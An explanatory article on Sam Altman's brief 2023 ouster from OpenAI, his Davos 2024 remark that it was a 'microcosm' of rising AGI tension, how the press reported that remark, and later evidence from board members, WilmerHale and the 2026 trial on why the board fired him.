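# Sam Altman's Davos 2024 remark that his ouster from OpenAI was a "microcosm" of rising AGI tension

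## What happened at OpenAI in November 2023?

On 17 November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, a chatbot, fired its chief executive, Sam Altman. By the night of 21 November, he had reached a deal to return. On 18 January 2024, at the World Economic Forum's annual meeting in Davos, Switzerland, Altman spoke on a panel called "Technology in a Turbulent World". He described the affair as "a microcosm" of the tension he expected to grow as the world approached artificial general intelligence, or AGI. OpenAI's unusual governance structure had allowed the board to fire Altman but left it with very little leverage afterwards.

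### AGI and the nonprofit in charge

AGI means AI that can do most intellectual or economically valuable work at least as well as people can, though there is no agreed definition. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites a 1997 definition that covers systems usable in almost any industrial or military operation that would otherwise need human intelligence, and notes that Google DeepMind preferred a five-level scale in 2023. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a definition based more on work than on cognition. In late 2023, Altman thought AGI might be four or five years away, according to *CEO of the Year 2023*, a TIME magazine profile (Bajekal, 2023).

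The definition of AGI also had financial consequences at OpenAI. According to The Economist's *OpenAI’s weird governance structure meant investors had no say*, Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, had a licence that covered only "pre-AGI" systems, and OpenAI's own board would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI.

That board ran a nonprofit. Altman, Elon Musk, Greg Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and others started OpenAI in 2015 as a research lab with $1 billion in pledged donations. By OpenAI's own account, it received only about $130 million of that. Building large AI systems costs far more, so in 2019 the nonprofit set up a company that could take investors' money, which OpenAI (2019) called a "capped-profit" company. First-round investors could earn up to 100 times what they put in. Anything beyond the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board kept control of the company. Investors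 and employees signed agreements accepting that the company's obligation to OpenAI's charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake".

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit. Directors of an ordinary company owe that duty to the company and its shareholders, but OpenAI wrote in its charter that "our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". Altman made the same point to Congress in May 2023. Not for Private Gain, a 2025 open letter from lawyers, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, later quoted his testimony. They were campaigning against a restructuring of OpenAI and had good reason to play up the old safeguards, but their legal point is simple: the directors had to serve the nonprofit's mission whether or not the company made a profit, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware could enforce that.

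Microsoft had put in $1 billion at first and by 2023 had committed as much as $13 billion, along with the computing power on which OpenAI's systems ran. It had no seat on the board. Nor did the venture capital funds that had bought in. The directors could "essentially take decisions unilaterally", Karen Brenner of New York University's business school told Fortune's reporter in Confino (2023), *OpenAI’s ‘unusual’ board could fire CEO Sam Altman without asking permission*. (OpenAI replaced the 2019 arrangement in October 2025. Under the new one, which the company sets out in OpenAI's *Our structure*, investors hold ordinary shares without a profit cap, and a nonprofit foundation appoints the company's directors.)

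OpenAI's board had six members before Altman's ouster in November 2023. Three worked at the company: Altman; Brockman, its president and the board's chair; and Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were independent and held no equity in OpenAI: Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, an AI policy expert at Georgetown University. The board had shrunk from nine members over the preceding months, and according to Bajekal, its members had argued over how to replace the three who had left. Under OpenAI's bylaws, a majority of directors could remove a colleague, so the four votes against Altman were enough on a board of six but would have been one short on a board of nine.

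### Five days

On the evening of Thursday 16 November, Sutskever asked Altman to talk at noon the next day. When Altman joined the video call, the whole board was there except Brockman. Sutskever told him that he was fired and that the news would go public shortly.

OpenAI (2023) published the announcement the same day. The directors wrote that after a "deliberative review process" they concluded that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which hindered them in carrying out their responsibilities. They no longer had confidence in his ability to lead. They gave no example of him being less than candid. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed Brockman as chairman and as a board member. They announced that he would stay at the company and report to the new chief executive, but he quit.

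Confino wrote, citing Axios, that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, learned of the firing a minute before it was announced. He was calm in public. In the first dated note in *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (Nadella, 2023), he affirmed Microsoft's commitment to the partnership and "to Mira and the team" but did not mention Altman.

Within hours, OpenAI employees threatened to leave unless the board resigned. On Saturday morning the directors contacted Altman. He has described this as a request to come back; people close to the board told TIME that the directors wanted to discuss how to stabilise the company before it fell apart. The talks lasted nearly 48 hours. Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief, joined the rest of the leadership in pressing for Altman's return. On Sunday night, 19 November, the directors replaced her with Emmett Shear,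 a co-founder of the video-streaming service Twitch. Nadella then announced that Altman and Brockman, "together with colleagues", would join Microsoft to lead a new AI research team.

Early on Monday Sutskever changed sides. After what Bajekal describes as a tearful confrontation with Brockman's wife, he posted, "I deeply regret my participation in the board's actions." He also signed a letter then circulating among the staff. Its signatories told the board that it was "incapable of overseeing OpenAI" and that they might resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, which had assured them of jobs for every OpenAI employee. According to the text in Neowin's *Over half of OpenAI's employees may quit unless the board leaves*, they would do so "imminently" unless all the directors resigned and the board appointed two new lead independent directors ("such as Bret Taylor and Will Hurd") and reinstated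 Altman and Brockman.

By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed, according to people with direct knowledge who spoke to the Financial Times. Its report ran in The Irish Times as *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Other outlets gave slightly different totals that day; Confino reported more than 700 out of roughly 750. By both counts, well over 90% had signed.

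The directors held out for another day. Late on Tuesday 21 November, California time, the two sides reached an agreement, and Altman posted that he was looking forward to returning. Nadella welcomed the changes to the board as a first step towards "more stable, well-informed, and effective governance".

Altman formally returned as chief executive on 29 November, when OpenAI announced it in a company post, as Metz (2023) reported in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*. The new board had three members: Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, as chair; Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary; and D'Angelo, the only member who remained from the previous board. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board, Microsoft gained a non-voting observer, and Murati returned to her previous post. The outgoing directors won some concessions. Neither Altman nor Brockman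 regained a board seat at that point, and the new board had to oversee an independent investigation of the whole episode, including Altman's conduct.

In the messages to staff that OpenAI published as Altman and Taylor's *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman already connected the crisis to AGI. He wrote that the ability to handle "stressful and uncertain situations" was among the most important things for a team that builds AGI safely, and he gave his colleagues "top marks".

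### Why the board could fire Altman but not keep him out

The directors had a strong legal position. Four of the six had voted to remove Altman, which was the majority they needed. Unlike at a normal company, no shareholder could vote them out. After Sutskever changed sides, D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner still held a majority, because Altman and Brockman were off the board and only four directors remained. The law firm WilmerHale later examined the episode and also found that the prior board had acted "within its broad discretion", according to the summary that OpenAI released.

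The directors did not control the things that made OpenAI worth controlling. The researchers could leave, and Microsoft's offer made that nearly painless, since a whole team could move together to a richer employer under the same boss. Microsoft also supplied the computing power, and Confino judged that withholding it gave the company even more leverage than withholding future funding. The venture investors had fewer options. Some looked into legal action, and Thrive Capital led an effort to get Altman reinstated, but mostly they could only threaten to withhold future investment.

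Employees had money at stake too. OpenAI had planned to let staff sell shares to outside investors about a week after the firing, at a price that valued the company at $86 billion, and some of them stood to make millions. The sale would fall through if the company collapsed. It would be too cynical to attribute the 747 signatures to money alone, since many signatories also thought the board had handled the firing badly, but the financial incentive favored signing. The three directors who held out had no shares and no part in running the company day to day. The founders had wanted directors with that independence, but it also meant that few employees had much reason to side with them.

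The directors seem not to have anticipated this. Bajekal's sources say that senior OpenAI leaders had already complained to them about Altman, so they expected the executives to react differently. They had also moved quickly and secretly because they feared Altman would rally support as soon as he became suspicious. Because of that secrecy, nobody was ready to defend the decision when it became public, and the directors then declined to give examples of the conduct they objected to. People familiar with the proceedings attribute that refusal to legal and confidentiality constraints. Employees had to decide whether to back a chief executive they knew without being told the details of the accusation against him.

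According to the staff letter, the directors had told OpenAI's leadership that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission". The charter gives that position some support, because in it OpenAI promised to count its mission as fulfilled if its work helped somebody else bring about beneficial AGI. A board with a duty to humanity can, in principle, decide that humanity is better off without the company. But a walkout would not have stopped the work, because most of the same people would have moved to Microsoft, whose directors answer to shareholders, leaving the nonprofit in charge of whatever remained. Vasant Dhar, a data scientist at New York University, told Confino that the board had "basically handed their IP to Microsoft on a platter". Once that was the likely alternative, holding firm no longer served even the mission the directors were there to serve.

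Altman had said at a Bloomberg conference in June 2023, "The board can fire me. I think that's important." The board did fire him that November, but many people concluded from what happened that this check did not work. Altman himself told TIME that the existing governance was "clearly" not good.

### What the public knew by mid-January 2024

Very little of this had an official explanation by the time Altman reached Davos. The directors had neither withdrawn their accusation that he lacked candour nor published an example. They had said that the dispute was not about the safety of OpenAI's products, the pace of its research or the commercialisation of its technology. Altman had written on X of "real misunderstandings" between himself and members of the board. Some news reports based on anonymous sources pointed to Altman's dealings with his fellow directors, and others to Sutskever's worry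 that the company was bringing products to market too quickly.

In early December, an OpenAI spokesperson told TIME that the company could not disclose details until the independent review was complete. Taylor and Summers, who made up the committee overseeing the review, announced on 8 December that they had chosen WilmerHale to conduct it. The firm's lawyers were still at work on 18 January. OpenAI released a summary of their findings on 8 March 2024, seven weeks after the Davos panel and the same day Fortune published *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024).

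## What did Altman say at Davos, and how was it reported?

Nobody on the Davos panel brought up Altman's ouster until the session was almost over. The 45-minute session began at 11:00 on 18 January 2024, according to *Technology in a Turbulent World* (2024), Digital Watch's AI-generated notes on the recording. CNN host Fareed Zakaria moderated. The other panellists were Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce; Julie Sweet, who runs the consulting firm Accenture; Albert Bourla, chief executive of Pfizer; and Jeremy Hunt, then the UK's finance minister. They discussed whether people could trust AI, how it would affect jobs and drug research, how governments should regulate it, and The New York Times's recent copyright lawsuit against OpenAI.

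Zakaria then said he would close with a question "slightly unrelated to all this". He asked what lesson Altman had learned from "perhaps the most widely publicised boardroom scandal in recent decades", other than to trust Satya Nadella. Altman's reply is about 450 words long in the World Economic Forum's transcript, and the microcosm remark is 19 of those words.

### Altman's answer

WilmerHale's investigation was still under way, and Altman began by saying he was "trying to think what I can say". At some point, he said, "you just have to laugh". He then said one obvious lesson was not to leave "important but not urgent problems" hanging. He said OpenAI had known its board had become too small and lacked the experience it needed, but 2023 had been such a wild year that "we sort of just neglected it".

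Altman then turned to AGI, introducing the subject as "one more important thing", which could mean either another equally important lesson or a more important one. He said that "the stakes, the stress, the level of tension" would all rise "as the world gets closer to AGI", but he did not define AGI or say when it might arrive. He said of the ouster that "for us, this was a microcosm of it", though "probably not the most stressful experience we ever face".

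Altman also said he had been observing for a while that with each step towards very powerful AI, "everybody's character gets like, plus 10 crazy points". The phrase sounds borrowed from role-playing games, where characters have numerical scores for their traits. He said the work was very stressful, and should be, because he and his colleagues were "trying to be responsible about very high stakes". He expected "more strange things" as the whole world got closer to very powerful AI, and said this called for better preparation, more resilience and more time spent thinking about the odd ways things can go wrong.

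Altman spoke most warmly about his staff. When the board first asked him about discussing his return, the day after firing him, he said no because he was "just very pissed". He soon changed his mind because he did not want the company's value destroyed or its people and customers let down. But he had also watched the executives run OpenAI without him and concluded that "the company would be fine without me", which he called his "best learning of the whole thing".

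The Forum produced its transcript with speech-recognition software and warns that it may contain errors. *OpenAI Episode Less "Nerve-Wracking" Than Race To Build 'AGI'* (2024), published the next day by the Indian broadcaster NDTV, partly corroborates the key passage by quoting the forecast and the microcosm remark in the same words. Its quotation starts at "a microcosm", so the words "for us" still depend on the software. Those words limit the comparison to OpenAI's own experience, but the "we" at the end of the sentence suggests the same limit even if the software misheard them.

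### Four claims in one passage

In the passage about AGI, Altman made a forecast, called his ouster a "microcosm" of rising tension, made a judgement about stress and gave some advice. Someone could accept any one of these and reject the others.

Altman forecast that stakes, stress and tension would rise as AGI approaches, and that strange events would become more common. He gave no date or measure, and he left it unclear who would feel the strain. He spoke of "the world" getting closer to AGI and "everybody's character" changing, but he may have meant mainly the people who build AI. A forecast this loose is hard to test, but it would be wrong if AI became much more powerful while the people and institutions around it grew calmer.

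Altman called the ouster a "microcosm," meaning a small case of this same tension with the characteristic features of the larger one. For that to be more than an analogy, the tension at OpenAI in November 2023 must have come at least partly from the approach of AGI. If the directors acted for reasons that could have arisen at a company unrelated to AI, Altman's forecast might still be right, but the ouster would be a poor example of it. He also suggested that worse was to come, saying the ouster was "probably not the most stressful experience" OpenAI would face.

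Altman thought the stress was appropriate, because people who take high stakes seriously ought to feel it. He had said something similar earlier in the session, when Zakaria asked why people such as Elon Musk were wrong to worry about AI. Altman replied that they were not "guaranteed to be wrong" and that the technology "could go very wrong". He said he liked that people were nervous, and that OpenAI had "our own nervousness". Applied to the ouster, this view is generous to both the directors and the executives, since it allows that they were all conscientious people under pressure, but it leaves open whether any of them acted well.

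Altman's advice to prepare, build resilience and think ahead depends least on the rest of his remarks, since a company could follow it after any leadership crisis. It also connects the AGI passage to his admission about the board, because leaving a board too small and too inexperienced for a year is the kind of unpreparedness he was warning against. The two explanations are compatible, since rising tension could explain why a conflict occurred and a neglected board could explain why it went so badly.

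The directors' stated reason for firing Altman, that he had not been consistently candid with them, did not come up. Zakaria had asked about lessons rather than causes, so Altman could omit it without dodging the question.

### What the press kept and what it changed

Much of the coverage left out the microcosm remark. Associated Press reporters Chan and Keaten (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s board was ‘sort of just neglected’*, led their account of Altman's answer with the board. They quoted the "crazy points" line but left out the two sentences in which he made his forecast and applied it to the ouster. That choice was defensible, because his admission that OpenAI had neglected its own board was much more concrete than a prediction about AGI.

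*Davos 2024* (Whiting, 2024), the Forum's own selection of Altman's key quotes from the session, omitted his entire answer about the ouster. Digital Watch's AI-generated notes included his lessons about neglected problems and the strength of the team, but not his point about tension rising as AGI gets closer.

Zakaria broadcast an edited version of the interview on his own CNN programme on 28 January, ten days after the panel, and it also left out the "microcosm" remark (CNN, 2024). The edit cut Altman's comments about the neglected board and the world getting closer to AGI as well. His answer goes almost directly from "I'm trying to think what I can say" to the "crazy points", followed by the "more strange things" he expected and his praise for the team. Viewers heard the most colourful part of his forecast, but not his view that the ouster was a small sample of what was coming.

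Outlets that used the remark tended to alter it. NDTV quoted it most fully, including Altman's hedge about the most stressful experience, but framed the story as a comparison between the ouster and the race to build AGI. The hedge implies that worse may come, but Altman said nothing about a race. NDTV's headline also puts "nerve-wracking" in quotation marks, though the word does not appear in the transcript of his answer.

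Hetzner (2024) wrote in the Fortune article *ChatGPT’s creator Sam Altman was asked what humans would still do better* that Altman had predicted more stress and tension for society, and that the ouster offered a glimpse of it. This reading has some basis in Altman's words, since he spoke of "the world" and "everybody's character". But it omits "for us", and so drops the restriction to OpenAI. Altman's wording could mean that the boardroom fight foreshadows more fights at AI companies or, a much larger claim, that it foreshadows turmoil across society.

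*Inside Davos*, an article on the technology website Techopedia, splices Altman's answer. It quotes him as saying that "this was a microcosm of it, but…" and then skips to his later sentence about expecting more strange things. The ellipsis removes the words "probably not the most stressful experience we ever face" and the "crazy points" passage, which the article had quoted earlier. Readers learn that Altman expected further trouble, but not that he thought it would probably be more stressful than the ouster.

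The Indian magazine Businessworld made the most consequential changes. It reported that Altman had hinted that conversations about AGI and powerful AI caused a "disconnection" between him and the board, which led to his firing. Altman had mentioned no such conversations. He had described what kind of event the ouster was, but Businessworld presented his remark as an explanation of what he and the board had disagreed over. The magazine also made two smaller errors. It replaced "AGI" with "very powerful AI" inside the quotation marks, probably because Altman used the second phrase a few sentences later, and it placed the panel on Friday instead of Thursday.

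### An earlier version in December

Businessworld's reading went beyond what Altman said at Davos, but he had given his own explanation of what caused the ouster five weeks earlier. On 12 December 2023, he appeared at a TIME magazine event marking its choice of him as CEO of the Year. TIME's editor-in-chief, Sam Jacobs, opened by asking, "what the hell happened?"

In the recording of the event published by TIME, Altman first said that OpenAI had gone in one year from an unknown research lab to a fairly well-known technology company, a change he thought takes most companies ten years. He then added what he called "something empathetic", saying that as "we get closer and closer to super intelligence", meaning AI that far surpasses people, everyone involved becomes more stressed and anxious and realises that the stakes are rising. He concluded, "And I think that all exploded."

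This goes further than the microcosm remark, which used the ouster to illustrate a tension that would grow. In December, Altman described the ouster as the explosion after the tension had built up. TIME's write-up treated the tension as a cause, introducing the line as Altman's explanation "of how his firing came about". Unfortunately, it dropped his preface about empathy. With the preface, the remark sounds at least partly like a gesture of goodwill towards the people who had fired him, and it is hard to tell how much of it he meant as an explanation of their conduct.

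That evening, Altman also made several other points that he would repeat at Davos. He said that OpenAI had always expected "some moment like this" on the way to AGI, although not so soon, and that he was proudest that his executives could run the company without him. He also admitted a governance failure, though not the neglect of the board. OpenAI had always said it did not want a small set of people to control AGI, he told Jacobs, and "we clearly got that wrong".

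A day earlier he had explained the turmoil without reference to AGI. Speaking in Atlanta on 11 December, in his first in-person appearance since his return, he said that everyone at OpenAI had had to do in six months what most companies do in five or ten years. "Obviously it led to all sorts of crazy stuff," he added, as Pringle (2023) reported in *Sam Altman says he doesn’t mind being humanity’s lightning rod for AI*. This explanation would fit any start-up that grew too fast. He used it again at Davos when he said that a "wild year" had caused OpenAI to neglect its board. By the time Zakaria asked his question, Altman had been using both explanations for more than a month, sometimes in the same answer.

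### The "soap opera" and the softer tone

Altman gave several other interviews at Davos that week, and in some he treated the ouster and AGI quite differently. In a conversation with Bloomberg's Brad Stone, he grew tired of questions about the five days in November and asked whether Stone really wanted to spend the audience's time on "the soap opera rather than like what AGI" was going to do (Pringle, *Sam Altman admits being pushed out of OpenAI was ‘wild’*, 17 January 2024). GZERO Media's *Different views* also describes him as balking at the subject and preferring to discuss AI's prospects.

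Altman's complaint that the soap opera of his ouster distracted from the important subject of AGI is at odds with what he told Zakaria. If the ouster was a microcosm of the tension that comes with AGI, it was evidence about that subject, and Stone was right to ask about it. Altman may have found a better answer by Thursday. The microcosm remark let him answer a question about his own firing with a point about AGI, which he had wanted to talk about all along.

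Altman also told Stone that the board had held all the power, and that a body in that position "has got to have some accountability too", which he called "a clear issue with what happened". That complaint is about OpenAI's design, so a larger and more experienced board, or calmer directors, would not have resolved it.

His statements about AGI are harder to reconcile with the forecast. In the Bloomberg conversation he placed AGI in the "reasonably close-ish future" and predicted that it would affect the world "much less than we all think". In a joint interview with Nadella on 17 January, he told The Economist (2024) that "the world will freak out for two weeks" once AGI was reached, and that people would then return to their usual concerns. He expected AGI to be "a surprisingly continuous thing", with a much better model each year. The next day he told the Davos panel that the stakes were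 very high and that the technology could go very wrong.

Most of this can be reconciled. Altman could have believed that daily life would change less than people feared while the people building AI came under growing strain, and a gradual approach to AGI fits his image of "crazy points" that add up with each step. It is harder to see why the strain should keep growing if AGI will upset the world for only two weeks.

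Altman came close to the microcosm remark in his joint interview with Nadella. Zanny Minton Beddoes, the editor-in-chief of The Economist, brought up the "pre-AGI" limit on Microsoft's licence and asked whether the two men feared another surprise from a future board. Altman joked that he believed in learning lessons early, "when the stakes are relatively low". He had therefore already expressed the idea that the ouster was a minor trial before larger ones when Zakaria asked his question the following day. Beddoes's point about the licence also suggests that Altman had a commercial reason to play down AGI as a dramatic moment, at least with Nadella beside him.

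Journalists who described Altman's manner that week mostly found him mild. The technology news site VentureBeat called him "noticeably softened" and "far less prophetic" about AGI. It contrasted his remarks with a February 2023 post in which he wrote that a misaligned superintelligent AGI, one whose aims diverge from people's, "could cause grievous harm to the world". It also noted that the change came after most members of a board focused on the dangers of AGI had left. The article came out before the microcosm remark, which Altman made on a panel the next day.

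Davies (2024) wrote *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls firing saga 'ridiculous' and has a softer tone* for Euronews after the panel and still came to much the same view. She quotes a shortened version of Altman's warning that "the stress will go up" as AGI approaches, along with his "crazy points" remark. Both fit awkwardly under a headline about a softer tone on the dangers of AI, and she does not discuss the mismatch. In GZERO Media's *How OpenAI CEO Sam Altman became the most influential voice in tech*, the analyst Azeem Azhar focused more on Altman's performance, describing him as "fine-tuned to absolute perfection", like one of his own models. Neither VentureBeat nor Davies examined Altman's claim that the ouster was a small instance of the tension to come.

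## Did the approach of AGI cause the ouster?

Whether the ouster was a microcosm of rising AGI tension depends largely on why four directors voted for it. They may have feared that Altman was leading OpenAI recklessly towards AGI. They may have had an ordinary quarrel with him that escalated because everyone involved thought AGI was coming. Or they may simply have decided that he was dishonest, and would have fired him for the same conduct at a company that had nothing to do with AI.

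Fear of AGI would be the best explanation if the directors had reacted to a technical advance or had tried to slow OpenAI's research. If AGI was only in the background, the directors should have complained about everyday matters such as candour and management, but minded them more because of what OpenAI was building. AGI would be incidental if people had made the same complaints about Altman when he held jobs unrelated to it, or if something unconnected with AI explains the timing of the firing.

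### The case for Altman's reading

The prior board existed to make sure that AGI benefited humanity, and on the day of the firing Sutskever defended the decision to employees as the board's duty to that mission. Karen Hao, a journalist, reports that he had also told three board members he did not think Altman was "the guy who should have the finger on the button for AGI". The line comes from an Atlantic article adapted from her 2025 book *Empire of AI* and based on interviews with more than 90 current and former employees, according to Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*

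Two and a half years after the ouster, people who had voted for it still described the decision partly in terms of AGI. They testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit, which accused Altman and Brockman of betraying OpenAI's charitable mission and went to trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Sutskever told the court that Altman's conduct was "not conducive to any grand goal", including safe AGI, according to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026). In a video deposition covered by The Mendocino Voice (2026), McCauley described growing doubts about whether the nonprofit board had meaningful oversight of the business at a time when the stakes "were going to get a lot higher", which is close to what Altman had said about the stakes at Davos.

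Altman himself credited the directors with this motive in a January 2025 Bloomberg interview, which the AI blogger Zvi quotes at length in *OpenAI #10*. He called the previous board "genuine in their level of conviction and concern about AGI going wrong". He also defended a director's much-mocked remark during the crisis that destroying the company could be consistent with the nonprofit's mission, calling it "what courage of convictions actually looks like". He added that the directors may also have believed that "AGI was right around the corner and we weren't being responsible with it".

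Altman qualified that last suggestion with a "maybe", and he had not taken part in the directors' deliberations. The concession is generous, but it also suits him, because firing him out of sincere fear of AGI would be a misjudgment about the future rather than an accusation that he lied to them.

### What WilmerHale found

WilmerHale's lawyers investigated the ouster for three months. They interviewed dozens of people, including members of the prior board, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of their findings, they concluded that a breakdown in trust between the directors and Altman caused the firing. They also concluded that the decision did not come from worries about unsafe or insecure products, how fast OpenAI was developing its technology, the state of its finances, or what it had told investors, customers and partners.

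If that is right, the directors were not trying to slow OpenAI down. Altman's own company had published a finding that the pace of development was not the issue, which is also hard to reconcile with what he told Bloomberg ten months later. But the finding is compatible with another kind of worry about AGI. A director could consider OpenAI's current products safe and its pace acceptable, and still not want someone whose word she doubted in charge of whatever came next.

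Taylor and Summers oversaw the review for OpenAI, which never published the full report. OODA Loop's *Sam Altman rejoins OpenAI board of directors* (2024) quotes Taylor telling reporters that the ouster was "simply a breakdown in trust between the board and Mr. Altman". OpenAI was about to put Altman back on its board, so it had an obvious interest in ruling out a safety scandal. Even so, the summary is not wholly flattering to him, since WilmerHale found that the prior board's announcement, which said he was not consistently candid, "accurately recounted" the directors' reasons.

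The lawyers also found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted without a full inquiry and without letting him respond. In the summary, OpenAI disclosed that the directors had stopped trusting him, but not whether their distrust was justified or whether WilmerHale thought he had misled anyone.

### Complaints about honesty

In a joint statement responding to the review, Toner and McCauley said they had told the investigators that "deception, manipulation, and resistance to thorough oversight should be unacceptable". Techlife News' *OpenAI has full confidence in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* (2024) adds that they considered accountability paramount for a technology "as potentially world-changing" as the one OpenAI was pursuing.

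Toner gave her first extensive account in May 2024, in a podcast interview covered by Hetzner (2024) for Fortune. She said Altman always had an innocuous explanation for any single incident, but after years of this, all four directors who fired him had concluded that they could not believe what he told them. She called that unworkable for a board, and directors of a company with no connection to AGI might well agree. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that the jury watched her video testimony at the 2026 trial. In it, she said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving Altman's "honesty and candor" and his resistance to oversight.

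Some press reports had linked the firing to Q*, a supposed breakthrough in AI reasoning and the best-known candidate for a technical trigger. Toner also called those reports "totally false" in an interview introduced in The Cognitive Revolution's *Helen Toner*.

One of Toner's examples concerns a paper on AI that she published in October 2023. She says that Altman lied to other directors afterwards to try to push her off the board. Sutskever recalled under oath that the paper praised Anthropic, a rival company run by former OpenAI staff, and called its publication by an OpenAI director "not far from obviously inappropriate". At one point he had supported asking her to leave the board. The paper was about AI, but the grievance it led to was a familiar boardroom one about a chief executive trying to choose who supervised him, allegedly by deceit. By Toner's account, the directors were already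 discussing Altman's removal by then, so their distrust must have begun earlier.

McCauley testified to "buckets of concerns" about Altman's leadership: resistance to oversight, lies, and worries that senior executives had raised. She said his behaviour had led to "repeated crisis events" and described a "toxic culture", with the board hearing that others were copying his dishonesty.

### Sutskever's memo

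The fullest written case against Altman is a 52-page memo that Sutskever sent to the three independent directors. On the first page, Sutskever accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting his executives against one another. Lawyers for Musk and OpenAI questioned Sutskever about the memo under oath on 1 October 2025, and a reader later posted parts of the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* online. He testified that the independent directors had asked him for the memo and that he thought the appropriate action was "termination". He did not send Altman a copy because he believed Altman "would just find a way to make" the discussions about him "disappear".

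Much of the memo is about management disputes of a kind that executives have in other industries too. Sutskever complained, for instance, that Altman had told him and a colleague conflicting things about how the company would be run. He also faulted Altman for neither accepting nor rejecting a demand by Dario Amodei, who now leads Anthropic, to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired.

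OpenAI's lawyer exposed a serious weakness in the memo. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever had not spoken to several of the people whose experiences he described. When the lawyer asked why not, Sutskever replied, "It didn't occur to me." He said he had since learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this", though he denied having learned any facts that changed his view.

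Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026) reports Murati's testimony that Altman told one person one thing and another "completely the opposite", and was sometimes deceptive with her and others. The journalist Keach Hagey describes Murati complaining to the board about years of dysfunction under Altman in *The Optimist*, her 2025 book about him, according to TBPN Digest's *Inside Sam Altman's firing* (2025).

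So the witnesses against Altman are less independent of one another than they appear, because Murati supplied much of what Sutskever gave the directors. Toner and McCauley also had reason to defend the decision, because they lost their board seats over it. Sutskever had the opposite incentive. He held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial, and he believed the company was probably paying his legal fees, yet he stood by his description of Altman's conduct.

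One of the memo's accusations of dishonesty also concerns AI safety. OpenAI had an internal Deployment Safety Board that reviewed models before release. Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about whether a colleague thought this safety board had to review GPT-4 Turbo, a new version of the company's main model. Hagey also reports that directors found Altman had misrepresented safety approvals for improvements to GPT-4. Sutskever admitted in his deposition that he did not know whether GPT-4 Turbo had gone through the review.

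If the accusation is true, it is still consistent with WilmerHale's finding, because the directors could have objected strongly to Altman misleading people about GPT-4 Turbo's review without particularly fearing the model itself. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour as an expert witness, told the jury that a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

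### Why November 2023?

By Sutskever's account, the timing had little to do with AGI. He testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until several directors left in quick succession and most of the remaining directors were not "obviously friendly with Sam". He could not remember why the others had left.

Sutskever already had doubts a year before the firing, when OpenAI had not yet released ChatGPT, so they began before the boom that Altman has blamed for much of the strain. Sutskever's testimony also makes Altman's other Davos lesson, about neglecting a shrinking board, look more important than Altman suggested, because the board departures made Altman's removal possible.

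Altman ran Y Combinator, a firm that invests in start-ups, before he became OpenAI's chief executive, but the evidence about why he left is too weak to show whether AGI mattered in his later ouster. Sutskever wrote in the memo that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for "creating chaos, starting lots of new projects, pitting people against each other". If so, similar conduct had caused similar trouble at a firm that was not building AGI. But Sutskever heard this from Murati, who was relaying a conversation with another OpenAI executive, and he never checked it. Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, has denied that the firm fired Altman and says it asked him to choose between the two jobs.

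### Short tempers or high standards?

Altman and the former directors agree that AGI raised the stakes, but they disagree about what followed. Altman says the strain affects everyone's character and makes people behave strangely. The former directors say their job required them to trust what Altman told them. McCauley testified that OpenAI's structure depended on its leaders keeping the board informed. Directors could not oversee a chief executive they could not believe, and that failure would do more harm as the technology became more powerful.

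Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026) describes the same worry among people close to Altman. Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz reported in the New Yorker that these people had privately questioned whether he could be trusted to run the company and lead a transformative technology. Farrow and Marantz drew on memos by OpenAI staff, including Sutskever and Amodei, which they called "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". Amodei left OpenAI years before the ouster, so distrust of Altman was not confined to the people who voted him out in November 2023.

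The known facts fit the directors' account better than Altman's. Sutskever testified that he had gathered evidence for about a year, which suggests the firing was not a sudden loss of nerve. WilmerHale found that the final stage was hasty, but Sutskever blamed the rush on the board's inexperience "in board matters". Stress about AGI may have affected some directors' judgement, but they have consistently given doubts about Altman's honesty as their reason. AGI helps explain why they thought honesty mattered so much. That gives the microcosm remark some truth, but it does not mean they fired him because they were nervous.

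### A microcosm of something else

Even before Altman's remark, some saw the ouster as a small version of a larger conflict between safety and commerce. The day after the firing, Fortune (2023) described a leading early theory that blamed the strain between OpenAI's nonprofit origins and its new commercial power. This strain overlapped with a wider split in the AI industry between "accelerationists", who want to build powerful AI quickly, and "doomers", who fear it could be catastrophic.

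A conflict between caution and commerce has two sides, and an observer can ask which was right. It could also break out long before anyone is close to AGI, wherever caution costs money. In Altman's account, there are no opposing sides because everyone feels the same pressure and becomes a little crazier. He therefore proposed preparation and resilience, whereas someone who blamed commerce might want stronger limits on investors.

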